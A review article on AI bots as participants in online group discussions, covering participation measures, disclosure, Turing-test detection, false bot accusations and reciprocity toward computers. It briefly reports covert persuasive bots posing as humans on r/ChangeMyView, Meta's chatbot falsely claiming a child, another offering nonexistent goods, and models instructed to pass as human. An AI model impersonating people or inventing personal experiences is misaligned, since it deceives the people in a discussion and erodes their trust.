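# AI agents as peers in online group discussion: effects on participation and the risk of over-persuasive bots

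## What bots do in online group discussions

An online group discussion is an exchange of written messages that all members can read, whether in a group chat, on a forum or under a news story. Bots, which are programs that post their own messages, have been part of such discussions for decades, mostly doing routine tasks such as deleting spam, greeting newcomers and posting the rules. Newer bots take part in the conversation itself. They usually run on a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, so they can argue, joke, ask questions or describe made-up personal experiences. Researchers are now testing whether these bots lead people to participate more or less, and how much they change a group's opinions.

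Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio offer AI characters that can join group conversations, and on the site Moltbook AI agents write every post and comment, as Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) point out in *AI-human hybrid conversations*. In November 2025 OpenAI began a trial of group chats in ChatGPT for up to 20 people. According to OpenAI's *Group chats in ChatGPT*, the model follows the conversation and works out when to respond and when to stay quiet. Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* (2025) noted at the time that most users still preferred to talk to AI alone. By mid-2026 OpenAI was closing the feature. Its notice *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* set 9 July as the last day for new members, with existing chats to become read-only later. Bots have also entered workplace meetings, and *From Human Gatherings to Human–Agent Meetings* (2026), a commentary in *Small Group Research*,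 describes AI as moving from the margins of teamwork to the role of participant.

It is much harder to count the bots that post as ordinary people. Reddit, a large collection of discussion forums, asks an account to prove that a person runs it only when the site already suspects a bot, according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026). In July, Hutchinson wrote in *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views* (2026) that the site's systems block about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day. That number is a poor measure of how many bots there are, because people write spam too and a bot that debates politely may never trigger a spam filter.

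### Live chats and threads

Most of the research takes place in one of two settings. One is live chat, where a few people are present at the same time and messages appear in order. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, ran two such experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people in the UK. Participants waited online until a group of four or five could form, then had ten minutes to discuss whether healthcare should use AI. In some groups, a bot called Alex posted at minutes two, five and eight. Each time, a language model compared the chat so far with a list of arguments that the researchers had drawn from a survey of 66 experts, picked at random one that nobody had raised, and posted it as a question ("Have you considered...?") with a short explanation.

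In a threaded forum, by contrast, people reply to a post or to one another's replies, forming branches that can develop over days. They don't have to be online at the same time, so slow typists aren't at a disadvantage. But a comment may never get a reply, and an early reply can determine which branch grows.

The experiments blur this distinction somewhat. Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, built a platform that looks like Reddit, with nested comments and emoji reactions, and put 680 Americans on it in groups of five. Each group had ten minutes per topic (cats versus dogs, the health benefits of oats, universal basic income), so the discussions looked like forum threads but moved at the pace of a live chat. In both experiments the members were strangers who were paid to take part, which matters for any claim about participation because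 people on a real forum can just read and leave.

### Role, disclosure and manner

A bot can join the discussion as an ordinary member, with a name and perhaps opinions or a life story. Such a peer-like bot has no special standing. A facilitator, which can be a program or a person, has special standing because its job is to run the discussion, for instance by inviting quiet members to speak or raising points that the group has missed.

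AI can also work as an assistant to one person. An assistant posts nothing itself, so it is not strictly a bot, and any of its words that reach the group appear under a human name. Møller and colleagues tested four assistants: a chat window beside the thread, ready-made replies that agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral, feedback on drafts, and ideas for starting a conversation. People with the chat window wrote longer comments than people in groups without AI (28.6 words on average, against 18.8), but they rated one another's comments as less informative and lower in quality.

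Both member and facilitator bots can be disclosed or covert. A bot is disclosed if it carries a label or has been announced as AI, and covert if readers get no such notice. How human a bot seems is separate from its role and disclosure, and depends on its name, style and persona (the age, job or history that its designers instruct it to adopt). For example, a disclosed bot can be chatty and warm, and a covert one can be impersonal.

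Writers on the subject often don't distinguish between a bot being undisclosed, being humanlike and taking part as an ordinary member, partly because real cases combine these features. The bots that researchers from the University of Zurich ran on r/ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit, had all three, so the results cannot show which were responsible for the bots' effect.

The second experiment by Vuk and colleagues separates the effect of an AI label from the effect of a moderator role. The same bot, with the same timetable and list of arguments, appeared to different groups as "Alex", "Alex (Moderator)", "Alex (AI Participant)" or "Alex (AI Moderator)". Adding "AI" to the name made no significant difference to how many distinct arguments people raised. Without the AI label, people raised more arguments when Alex was a moderator than when Alex was an ordinary member, by about a quarter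 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average). Some of this effect may come from colour, because the chat highlighted the unlabelled moderator's messages in orange and left the ordinary member's plain. Every version of the bot used the same stiff formula, so some people who saw only "Alex" may well have guessed that it was a bot.

A bot's role also includes how prominent it is in the discussion. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), pairs of people had an AI agent that either sat "at the table" from the start or waited at the edge until they invited it in. Most pairs who invited it in kept it there for the rest of the discussion.

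### What researchers measure

The simplest measures of participation are how many messages people write and how long they are, and one can change without the other. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) studied groups with senior and junior members, some of which had an AI agent to support the juniors. With one version of the agent, juniors typed about 709 characters each, compared with 578 in groups without it, while the number of messages did not change significantly. The evidence for the increase in length is weak, because it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

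Participation balance is how evenly the messages are spread over the human members. Møller and colleagues measure it with normalised Shannon entropy. For each member, take the share *p* of all messages, multiply it by its natural logarithm and change the sign. Add up the results, then divide by the logarithm of the number of members. The score is 0 if one person writes everything and 1 if all write equally often. Suppose five members post 10, 5, 3, 1 and 1 messages:

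| Member | Messages | Share *p* | −*p* ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.50 | 0.347 |
| B | 5 | 0.25 | 0.347 |
| C | 3 | 0.15 | 0.285 |
| D | 1 | 0.05 | 0.150 |
| E | 1 | 0.05 | 0.150 |

The last column adds up to about 1.28. The logarithm of 5 is about 1.61, so the score is roughly 0.79.

Now a bot joins and posts 10 messages, while the five people post exactly as before. The total rises by half, from 20 to 30, so a platform that counts messages would report a livelier discussion. The humans still wrote 20 messages, and their balance is still 0.79. If an analyst mistakenly counts the bot as a sixth member, the score rises to 0.83, even though D and E have said no more than before. Their share of the discussion has fallen from one message in 20 each to one in 30.

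The balance score can mislead even when it excludes the bot's messages. Suppose that A posts 5 messages instead of 10 because the bot is so active. The human score rises to 0.88, but the humans have written a quarter fewer messages. This would be crowding out, a fall in human contributions caused by a bot's contributions, yet it would look like progress from the balance score alone. The score has to be read alongside the number of human messages.

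Different studies also use different scales. *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025), a study of students who solved problems in groups, measures equality as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. Its groups scored around 0.87 to 0.89 with or without an AI teammate, and the number and length of messages did not differ significantly either. The five members above would score only 0.56 on that scale, so its figures can't be compared directly with entropy scores.

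Vuk and colleagues divide each person's number of comments by the group's average and report that the bot had no effect on balance. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ratios average exactly 1 in any group, however lopsided. For the five members above, for example, they are 2.5, 1.25, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25. A regression that compares the average ratio in groups with and without a bot will therefore find no difference, whatever the bot does, except small ones where the data are missing a member. Detecting a change in balance requires comparing how widely the ratios spread.

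Researchers also measure whether people in a thread get replies. Chakraborty and colleagues, who placed bots in students' discussion threads, counted the participants who received no reply. It matters who replies, because a bot that answers everyone brings this count to zero even if no human reads the comments. Møller and colleagues estimated the odds that a comment would get a direct reply, adjusting for the topic, the time left and how busy the thread was. The odds were about a third higher for comments written with the help of a conversation starter tool than for other comments in the same groups. However, people chose when to use the tool, and they may have done so when they had something worth answering.

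The range of ideas is harder to measure. Vuk and colleagues used a checklist of arguments. They removed the bot's messages and had a language model mark which arguments appeared in each human comment. Two authors checked a sample of 100 comments by hand and agreed with the model 80% of the time. In the second experiment, groups without a bot raised 15.4 distinct arguments on average, and groups with one raised between 16.2 and 17.4. Another method scores how similar each pair of comments is in meaning and treats low similarity as a sign of breadth. Neither method can identify where an idea came from. People who repeat the bot's argument in their own words count as having broadened the discussion, and in *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* the agent did supply most of the new ideas while the humans built on them.

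Finally, researchers ask people how free they felt to speak, though the answers may not match the message log. In the first experiment by Vuk and colleagues, the bot made no difference to whether people thought everyone had an equal chance to contribute. In the second, all four versions of the bot lowered that rating, by between 0.12 and 0.20 standard deviations. Another weakness of questions about willingness is that they often require people to predict their own behavior. After using the chat assistant in the study by Møller and colleagues, people were more inclined to agree that AI suggestions would make them more likely to join online discussions, but this doesn't show whether they later joined any.

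### Influence and silence

A bot that changes who speaks may also change what people think. In 1955, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two ways in which groups do this. They separated informational influence, in which people take what others say as evidence about how things are, from normative influence, in which people go along with others to fit in or avoid disapproval.

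Deutsch and Gerard built on the work of Solomon Asch, who had asked people to judge the length of lines aloud after several others, all working with the experimenter, had given the same wrong answer. Many gave that answer too, but far fewer did when even one other person disagreed with the group. When Deutsch and Gerard let some participants answer anonymously, conformity fell, which suggests that people conformed partly to gain approval, but it did not disappear. They attributed the remaining conformity to people treating the others' answers as information.

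One way to tell normative from informational influence is to ask people privately, after the discussion, what they think. If someone agreed with the group in the chat but returns to their old view in a confidential survey, the influence was probably normative. Whether a bot is disclosed may also affect which kind of influence it has. A disclosed bot can have informational influence, because an argument about rare symptoms, for example, can be good evidence whoever posts it. It is less clear why anyone would fear a program's disapproval. A covert bot could have normative influence too, because readers take it for another person whose opinion of them might matter.

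The same wish not to stand alone can keep people from speaking at all. In 1974, the German public opinion researcher Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann called this process the spiral of silence. People watch for signs of which view is gaining ground, and those who think they are in the minority keep quiet to avoid isolation. Their silence makes the other side look larger than it is, which discourages others from speaking. The perceived majority, which may differ from the real one, drives the spiral.

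A single covert bot can change how opinion appears to be divided in a small group. If five members are split three to two, a bot that sides with the two makes the group look evenly divided, and one that sides with the three makes it look like four against two. Vuk and colleagues hoped for something like the first case, expecting that a bot that voiced missing arguments would encourage people with unpopular views to speak up, as the lone dissenter did in Asch's experiments. Their measure of balance was unlikely to detect this effect even if it occurred. They also suspect that paying people to contribute evened out participation in all groups, with or without a bot. When people must post to get paid, it is hard to tell who would otherwise have stayed silent.

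## When people cannot tell a bot from a person

Mistaking a bot for a person means believing that a human writes its messages. People may also thank a bot or apologise to it while knowing that it is a program, so treating a bot as a person doesn't always mean mistaking it for one. Researchers can't tell the two apart from a chat log, because "thanks, good point" could come from either case. They have to ask people what they thought they were talking to.

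### One-to-one tests

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, gave interrogators five minutes to chat with both at once. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a humanlike character, interrogators picked it as the human 73% of the time.

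Guessing would have given GPT-4.5 a score of 50%. Its higher score means the interrogators noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it, because GPT-4.5 fitted their idea of a person better than the real people did. Each time they judged it to be human, they also labelled a real person as the machine.

The result depended heavily on the persona. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, describe it as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without this persona, GPT-4.5's score fell to 36%, even though the model still had instructions to convince the interrogator that it was human. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 56% with the persona and 38% without. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23%, partly because some interrogators didn't think an AI would be so rude.

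Interrogators still could not reliably tell bots from people in a longer, 15-minute version of the test, picking GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time and Llama 56%. Their age, knowledge of language models and frequency of chatbot use did not consistently predict how well they judged.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, because it has less Finnish text to learn from and everyday Finnish differs markedly from formal Finnish. Their judges questioned a person and ChatGPT 5.2 in games lasting 30 to 100 minutes. Of the 36 judges, 17 correctly identified the model, 16 chose wrongly and 3 were too unsure for their answers to count. A test this small could miss a moderate ability to spot the model.

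Judges were wrong more often than right when they relied on language, most often by taking colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. They did slightly better than chance when they went by memories, feelings and tastes. In the American tests, though, questions about human experiences were among the least effective, so no single kind of question seems to reliably expose a bot.

### Bots in a group

Bots should be harder to detect in a group thread than in a one-to-one test. A bot being tested has to answer each of the interrogator's questions, but a bot in a thread can skip a question it would handle badly, and someone else may answer first. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators were most accurate when they typed nonsense or tried to override the program's instructions, and few people would do that to a stranger in a discussion about healthcare. Messages in a thread are often short, and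 members have to follow the topic and several other people. An interrogator also knows that exactly one of the two respondents is a machine, while members of an ordinary thread tend to assume that everyone is human until something makes them doubt it.

These are reasons to expect worse detection, but the studies don't measure the difference because they don't put the same bot in both settings. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of an ordinary group. The researchers had 786 people work in chats of three on a survival ranking, an ethical dilemma or a piece of creative writing. Some groups included one or two unannounced AI agents. Afterwards, people labelled each teammate as human, AI or "not sure".

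Participants labelled 31.7% of their AI teammates and 27.6% of their human teammates as AI. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and would be of little practical use even if it were real. Participants did rate the bots slightly lower on humanness (5.10 out of 7, against 5.40 for humans), so they may have sensed some difference. A computer classifier could separate bots from people very accurately using clues in the messages. But participants relied on fast replies, fluent writing and a scripted feel, which had little to do with who was human.

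People can do better when they know there is a bot to find. In *Time to Talk*, Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025) put an AI player into 21 games of Mafia, a game of hidden roles in which players discuss whom to vote out. The agent decided when to speak as well as what to say, and before posting it waited about as long as a person would take to type the message. Players knew that one of the 7 to 12 characters was an AI, and 59.6% picked the right one afterwards. Guessing would have succeeded only about 15% of the time, although the paper describes players as struggling to detect the agent. The agent ran on a small model and averaged nearly 11 words a message, compared with about four for humans.

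Bots were also fairly easy to spot in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026). After three minutes in rooms of four, human judges scored 72% at telling bots from people, although only half of the members they picked as human were human. The bots again used small, freely available models. They posted about three and a half times as often as the people, in messages more than three times as long. With only 17 human participants, the study mainly shows that a talkative bot with little tuning can be easy to spot.

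People who only read a discussion can't ask the participants anything. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed people a real Reddit thread beside one written entirely by a model, on the same topic and with the same structure. Readers identified the human thread 61% of the time, and longer threads were not reliably easier. Knowing the subject may not help either. In *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026) asked people to separate human from AI advice about diabetes or back pain. Neither living with the condition nor training in recognising AI text made a difference.

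### Suspecting people of being bots

In the study by Yan and colleagues, people labelled 27.6% of their human teammates as AI. They used the label 462 times and were correct 217 times, or 47%. Since 44% of the teammates were AI, labelling teammates at random would have been correct almost as often.

The same habits would do more harm where bots are rare. Suppose that 50 of a forum's 1,000 members are bots, and that members judge each other as participants did in this experiment. They would flag about 16 of the bots and 262 of the humans, so 94% of the members they flagged would be people. Real forum users don't judge everyone and may speak up only when they feel sure, but that would not prevent many mistakes if they rely on the wrong signs.

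People can suspect a bot even when everyone in the discussion is human. In the human–human chats in *A Turing Test for "Localness"* (2025), participants judged their partners to be "human" and "LLM" roughly equally often. In another experiment, 61% of participants in human-only threads thought an AI was present. Being asked about AI probably encourages such answers, so these figures likely overstate how much people suspect one another when nobody asks.

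In *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, Elmas (2026) studied suspicion through people's behaviour rather than by asking them about it. The study analysed more than a million checks that members of the public made between 2020 and 2023 on Botometer, a website where anyone could enter a Twitter account and get a score for how automated it looked. The checked accounts were typically older than accounts in general, with a median age of 1,418 days against 728, and had about four times as many followers. Names ending in a long string of digits, which many people take as a sign of a bot, were barely more common among them. Accounts that drew suspicion from many people had higher bot scores, so the public's suspicions weren't baseless. However, a check can reflect curiosity as well as suspicion, and most of the data come from before chatbots based on large language models were widespread.

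Elmas cites research by Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner, who found that people on Twitter increasingly call others bots to discredit and dehumanise them in political arguments. The accusation lets people dismiss an argument without answering it, and the person accused cannot easily prove in text that they are human.

The evidence on trust is mixed. In *Observer Perceptions of GenAI Use and Interpersonal Trust*, a survey of 406 people, those who perceived more AI use by someone they knew also trusted that person less and saw them as less warm and less competent. The survey relied on memory and can't show which came first, since people may be quicker to suspect AI in someone they already distrust. *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* tested trust more directly with a game in which players read messages from partners and decided how far to trust them. AI help with writing the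 messages had almost no effect on trust, and telling readers about the help made no relevant difference.

People may be less trusting in a discussion that mixes bots and humans than they were in that game. Shulman and colleagues describe an earlier study of an online marketplace in which people mistrusted profiles they suspected AI had written, but only when those profiles appeared alongside human-written ones. Readers who see only one kind of profile have less reason to sort honest authors from dishonest ones.

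These studies measured trust, not whether people reply less to someone they suspect or whether the accused stop posting. The best-documented false accusations come from schools, where the stakes are higher and teachers often rely on detection software. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 10% of US teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. The rate was twice as high among Black teenagers as among white and Latino teenagers. The paper also cites evidence that detectors are more likely to flag non-native English speakers' writing. Forum readers could easily make a similar mistake about someone who learned English from textbooks and writes it formally.

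People accused of using AI sometimes speak up. *Unpacking Generative AI in Education* (2025) found 108 Reddit posts by students who said they had been falsely accused of cheating with AI. These posts drew 4,893 comments, or about 45 each. Another 33 posts, by students who admitted cheating with AI and getting caught, averaged about four. These counts include only students who chose to post, so they can't show how many went quiet.

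In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones advises people to be much less confident that strangers online are human. The advice is reasonable given the odds, but it won't help anyone decide which strangers to doubt. Unless people also learn better clues, they will catch more bots mainly by accusing more humans. Trusting everyone is also risky. On r/ChangeMyView, users raised no alarm about the covert bots in their discussions.

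### Mixed authorship and unnoticed labels

Pasting a model's answer into a thread is a form of AI-mediated communication, which *Human 2.0?* defines as conversation in which AI helps shape the messages people send to one another, or even writes parts of them. It differs from running a bot because a person decided to post the answer and can take responsibility for it. Readers who assume that this person wrote the answer are mistaken, although they are correct that a person is taking part.

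AI-generated posts are common on some sites. In *LLMs Killed Q&A Stars?*, Shin and Son (2026) ran a detector on 1.46 million answers from Naver Knowledge iN, South Korea's most popular question-and-answer site. It flagged 75,558 of them, about 5%, as AI-generated. In tests, the detector wrongly flagged just under 1% of human answers, so up to about a fifth of the flagged answers could be false alarms. Readers voted on the flagged answers much as they did on others, and askers were about as likely to select them as the best. The people who posted them were more likely than other users to reveal who they were and to hold a badge for expertise, which would be unlikely if they were using AI to hide their identity.

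On a site for factual questions, readers may care mostly about whether the answer works, but someone in distress wants to hear from a person. In *PeerPen* (2026), a study of an AI writing tool for mental health forums, several volunteers said they would not use the tool to answer suicidal posts, no matter how good it was. One called using AI there "a violation of trust".

*Stuck in the Turing Matrix* (2026) distinguishes inauthentic uses of AI from deceptive ones. Programmers whose employers make them use AI-generated code are being inauthentic, but they aren't deceiving anyone. By the same reasoning, a forum member who posts an AI-generated story of illness as a personal memory is being deceptive, but one who writes "ChatGPT suggested this" is not.

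An account that a person and a program run together is harder to classify. Botometer let its users label such an account a "cyborg", and they chose that label in 897 of 5,710 responses. It makes more sense to classify each message than the whole account. If a program posts overnight and the owner replies during the day, a reader who believes that a person wrote everything is mistaken only about the overnight messages. If the owner reads and approves every draft, the case is the same as pasted text. If the owner approves hundreds of drafts without reading them, readers would be right to feel that they had been talking to a bot.

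A labelled bot can also pass for a person if nobody notices the label, and people can recognise a covert bot without one. Vuk and colleagues put the AI label in the name of their bot, Alex, which people could easily skip in a busy chat. When a label makes no difference to how people behave, as in that experiment, they may not mind talking to a bot, or they may never have seen the label. Asking participants afterwards what they thought Alex was would help to separate these explanations.

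## Treating a known bot as a person: slips and reciprocity

People who know they are talking to a bot may still thank it, apologise to it, call it "he" or "she", ask what it did at the weekend or take offence at its tone. Researchers have no settled name for this, but "anthropomorphic slip" is a working label for a moment when someone who knows a bot is a bot speaks or acts as if it were a person. The title of *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, the study in which pairs could invite an AI agent into their discussion, contains two examples, guilt towards a program and the word "her".

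Other behaviour can look just like a slip. Some people sincerely believe that a program is a person. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites the case of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who asserted that the company's LaMDA model was a person and deserved to be treated as one. If Lemoine thanked LaMDA, it was not a slip, because he was acting on that belief. Other people are playing, such as someone who knows that a bot had no childhood but asks about it to see what the bot will make up.

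Group members may also be polite to a bot for the benefit of the humans in the chat, since snapping at it could make them look unpleasant. Researchers can reduce this effect by studying private messages or people who are alone with a machine, though participants may still want to look polite to the researcher.

A slip is something a person does, so the term doesn't cover a bot's false claims to a human life. In April 2024 a parent asked a private Facebook group in New York City about schools for children who are both gifted and disabled. 404 Media's *Facebook's AI Told Parents Group It Has a Gifted, Disabled Child* reports that Meta's AI chatbot answered that it had such a child, at a specific public school in the city. It later apologised and said it had no "personal experiences or children". Discover's *AI chatbots are intruding into online communities* describes a chatbot that offered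 a camera and an air conditioner that did not exist to a group near Boston for swapping unwanted items. Newsday described the New York account as an official Meta AI chatbot, so group members had a chance to know what it was. A parent who asked it how its child was getting on would have been making a slip if they had noticed the bot's name, and an ordinary mistake if they hadn't.

### Social habits without belief

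The best-known explanation of slips, called "computers are social actors", comes from work that Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves, Youngme Moon and others began in the early 1990s. According to this account, cues such as language, praise or a familiar role can trigger social habits that people follow without much thought. A computer that gives the right cues therefore gets a social response even from someone who would never call it a person.

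*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) summarises Reeves and Nass's evolutionary explanation for why people respond socially to machines. Reeves and Nass argued that for nearly all of human history only living things behaved socially, so people evolved fast, automatic reactions to social behaviour and have had no time to evolve different ones for machines. They distinguished these reactions from anthropomorphism, which they defined as a conscious belief that an object has human qualities. By that definition, many slips wouldn't count as anthropomorphic.

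The first well-known test, from 1994, concerned politeness. People tend to judge an interviewer's performance more kindly when the interviewer asks about it than when someone else does. In the experiment, a computer taught students 20 facts about American culture, tested them on 12 questions and praised its own teaching. Students rated it 5.6 out of 10 when they answered on the same computer and 4.5 when they answered on an identical one in another room. The program had no face or voice, and it never called itself "I". *Talking body* recounts later studies in which people thought better of a computer labelled "teammate" and preferred computers that flattered them.

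*I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop* (Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues, 2012) reports that participants in this research generally doubted that they would treat a computer as more than a tool. Under the theory, the habits don't depend on believing that the computer is a person, so it predicts such denials. Researchers therefore can't test the theory by asking people, and have to infer the habits from differences in behaviour.

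### The reciprocity experiment

Giving a kind rating takes no effort. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, asked whether people would do some work for a computer that had helped them. That would be reciprocity, which means returning a favour, a disclosure or a courtesy because one has received one.

In one experiment, 76 people did two seemingly unrelated tasks. In the first, a computer appeared to search the web for information they needed, and returned either very useful or mediocre results. In the second, a computer asked for help building a colour palette to match human perception, and people could compare as many colours as they liked. Half did the second task on the same computer as the first, and half on a different but identical one.

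People who had received good help and stayed at the same computer made 11.0 comparisons on average, while those who had received equally good help but moved to the other computer made 5.9. The people who stayed also worked longer, 104 seconds versus 60.

Moving half the participants to another machine rules out the simplest objection, that useful results put people in a generous mood, because they would then have been generous to either computer. The effect of switching machines also depended on how good the help had been, whereas a simple dislike of starting again at a new machine should have applied after mediocre help too. After mediocre help, the people who stayed made more mistakes than the people who moved, which Fogg and Nass call retaliation.

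The evidence on quality is less convincing. Fogg and Nass report that people did better work for the computer that had helped them, based on 4.47 correct comparisons, against 3.19 for people who had moved to another computer. But people who make more comparisons are likely to get more right. If the scores cover every comparison, people were right about 41% of the time with the helpful computer and 54% with the other one.

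The extra work may also have a less social explanation. A computer that has just found good information looks competent, so people may have expected it to make good use of their answers. In that case, they would have worked harder because it seemed worthwhile, without feeling that they owed the computer anything.

Similarly, in *Understanding reciprocity in human–robot interactions through completion of a pregiving favor*, an experiment with 72 people, participants were more likely to buy raffle tickets from the humanoid robot Pepper if it had first done them a favour. But Pepper has a body and shares a room with people, so it gives off many social cues that a name in a chat window doesn't.

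### Failed replications and the novelty argument

Gerritsen and colleagues tried to reproduce part of the reciprocity experiment. Fifty-four psychology students ranked items by usefulness for surviving in a desert, with a computer that supplied either relevant or irrelevant facts. The computer then asked them to rank colours by brightness, as many times as they liked. Whether the facts had been relevant made no significant difference to how many rankings they did.

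This was a weak test. Everyone stayed at the same computer, so the experiment lacked the comparison that Fogg and Nass relied on. The number of rankings also varied widely among students, with a standard deviation of 11.5 even after the researchers removed seven people who did far more than the rest. With so much variation and so few students, a true difference of about five rankings, close to what Fogg and Nass found, would have reached statistical significance only about a third of the time.

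One result counts against the idea that the students treated the computer as they would a person. Agreeable people usually return favours more readily than others, but among students with the helpful computer, the more agreeable ones did fewer rankings for it.

Heyselaar's replication of the 1994 politeness study is much stronger. It followed the original script with 132 people, enough for a good chance of detecting an effect about a third as large as the original. The average rating was 5.7 whether people answered on the tutor's own computer or on a different one.

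Heyselaar points out that politeness could have gone undetected because people today may assume that all computers are connected, and so that the tutor would have access to what they told the other machine. Both groups' ratings were close to the 5.6 from the polite group in 1994 and well above the 4.5 from the other group. This is consistent with everyone being polite, but the comparison is shaky because the ratings came from different students nearly 30 years apart.

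Heyselaar's own explanation is that the novelty has worn off. In the early 1990s people mostly used computers for word processing and email, so a computer that praised and taught them was new, but it no longer was by 2022. The paper cites a study in which people chatted for three weeks with a chatbot meant to be a friend and found it less likeable and believable with each conversation. Heyselaar expects people to stop treating today's chatbots and robots as social actors too, as these become ordinary.

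*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, by contrast, predicts that the social effect will hold for chatbots, because they are still emerging and give much richer social cues than desktop computers did. If slips depend on novelty, they should fade as people get used to chatbots, but if they depend on social cues, they should last for as long as chatbots talk like people.

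The novelty argument is hard to test because researchers can easily decide after the fact what was novel. Heyselaar counts a 2003 text chatbot as familiar technology, which would explain why it drew no social response, and a 2005 voice-controlled navigation system as new, which would explain why it drew one. The 1994 study also had only ten people in each group, and experiments that small often exaggerate an effect or find one that isn't there. Researchers therefore can't determine by testing an old machine today whether the effect has faded or was never as large as it looked.

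People's habits with bots may also change rather than disappear. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a proposal that people who use such systems a lot gradually develop social scripts for machines, instead of relying on the ones they use with humans. Someone who types "please" to a chatbot could then be following a habit learned from chatbots. It would look like a slip in a log, but the person would not be treating the bot as human, even by habit.

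### Which responses carry over from humans to bots

Politeness and favours to desktop computers are narrow evidence of how people treat bots in general. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled 468 results from 146 studies published between 2003 and 2024. Each study compared people who interacted with one artificial agent (a chatbot, virtual human or robot) with people who interacted with one human. The review included only studies in which the agent performed as well as the human, so any differences shouldn't come from agents being worse at the task.

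People behaved less generously towards agents than towards humans, by a medium-to-large margin. For instance, they shared less money with agents in games where one player decides how to split a sum. They also felt less guilt and acted less morally towards agents, though this gap was smaller. They thought agents were less likeable and competent, and held them less responsible for what happened.

Yet people told agents as much about themselves as they told humans, relied on agents as much when taking risks, and matched agents' behaviour about as closely. For these responses, the statistical evidence favours no real difference. It is inconclusive on whether people said they trusted agents as much as humans and whether they enjoyed the interaction as much.

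So people may talk to a bot much as they talk to a person while feeling that they owe it less. Conversational slips such as thanks and small talk take almost no effort, so they could be common even if few people would give up time or money for a bot. These results don't fit the strongest versions of the social actors account, in which people treat computers just as they treat one another.

The gap in likeability was also no longer significant when the agent and human looked alike, or when the interaction was mainly about communicating. In a text chat, people and bots both appear as names beside text, so a bot may be less disadvantaged there than a robot or an animated character would be. However, none of the studies was about groups, where people can choose to reply to a bot or to one another.

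### Reciprocity in a group

Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) tested reciprocity on Reddit in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*. Between April 2025 and January 2026, they picked 2,442 posts and comments by fairly inexperienced users in 12 forums about advice or general knowledge. They gave most of these users an award, a badge that costs the giver about a dollar and gives the recipient little beyond recognition. The remaining ninth served as a control group.

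The award came from an account that looked human ("Hi, Reddit stranger") or from an obvious bot ("I'm a bot, beep boop"). In a short message, the sender praised the user's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or explained that the post had won a lottery. Other users could see the badge, but only the recipient could see who had sent it and why. Recipients sent any thanks by private message, so thanking the sender could not impress other users.

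Recipients were more likely to write back to the apparent human than to the bot. Replies to the bot were so rare that the researchers couldn't compare reply rates across its four messages. When the sender appeared human, people replied less often to the lottery message than to praise for their logic or morals, which suggests that they were responding to being appreciated as well as to the gift.

Only the replies to the bot could be slips. The researchers ran both accounts, so anyone who thanked the "Reddit stranger" for noticing their post was mistaken about who had noticed it. Few people replied to the bot, but they may still have felt grateful, since many may have assumed that nobody would read a thank-you note sent to a bot.

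Neither kind of award led people to post more over the next 12 hours. Those who won the bot's lottery wrote fewer and shorter contributions than the control group, and Oda and colleagues suggest that automated awards can backfire. The difference may well be due to chance. They had planned to correct for the number of comparisons they made, but reported uncorrected figures. The clearest sign of a backfire, a drop in the total length of what people wrote (*p* = 0.009), would not be significant after the planned correction, even if it covered only the eight comparisons between an award and no award. An earlier Reddit experiment did find that awards increased effort, though it used anonymous awards under an older system. Posting more on Reddit does nothing for the account that gave the award, so these results are little evidence about reciprocity.

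A bot's contributions are harder to ignore in a small group discussion than the bot's award was on Reddit. In *Ethics Training Agents* (Seo, Jang and colleagues, 2026), 45 science and engineering students discussed the ethics of a contact lens that records what its wearer sees. Each of the 15 groups had three students, three AI peers and an AI facilitator, and the students knew which members were AI. Each AI peer had a name, a university subject and an ethical outlook. One emphasised care for people at risk of exclusion, another emphasised duties and principles, and the third emphasised practicality.

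Afterwards the students privately rated their fellow members, and they put the other humans above every AI peer for contribution to the discussion, variety of perspectives and influence on their own thinking. In interviews they explained that the AI peers agreed too readily and gave too little reasoning.

Students also judged the bots' mistakes more harshly than a person's. One student trusted an AI peer less after it suggested putting an LED in a contact lens, even though its background was in social welfare. The student said they would have excused the same idea from a human student of social welfare, who couldn't be expected to know the engineering.

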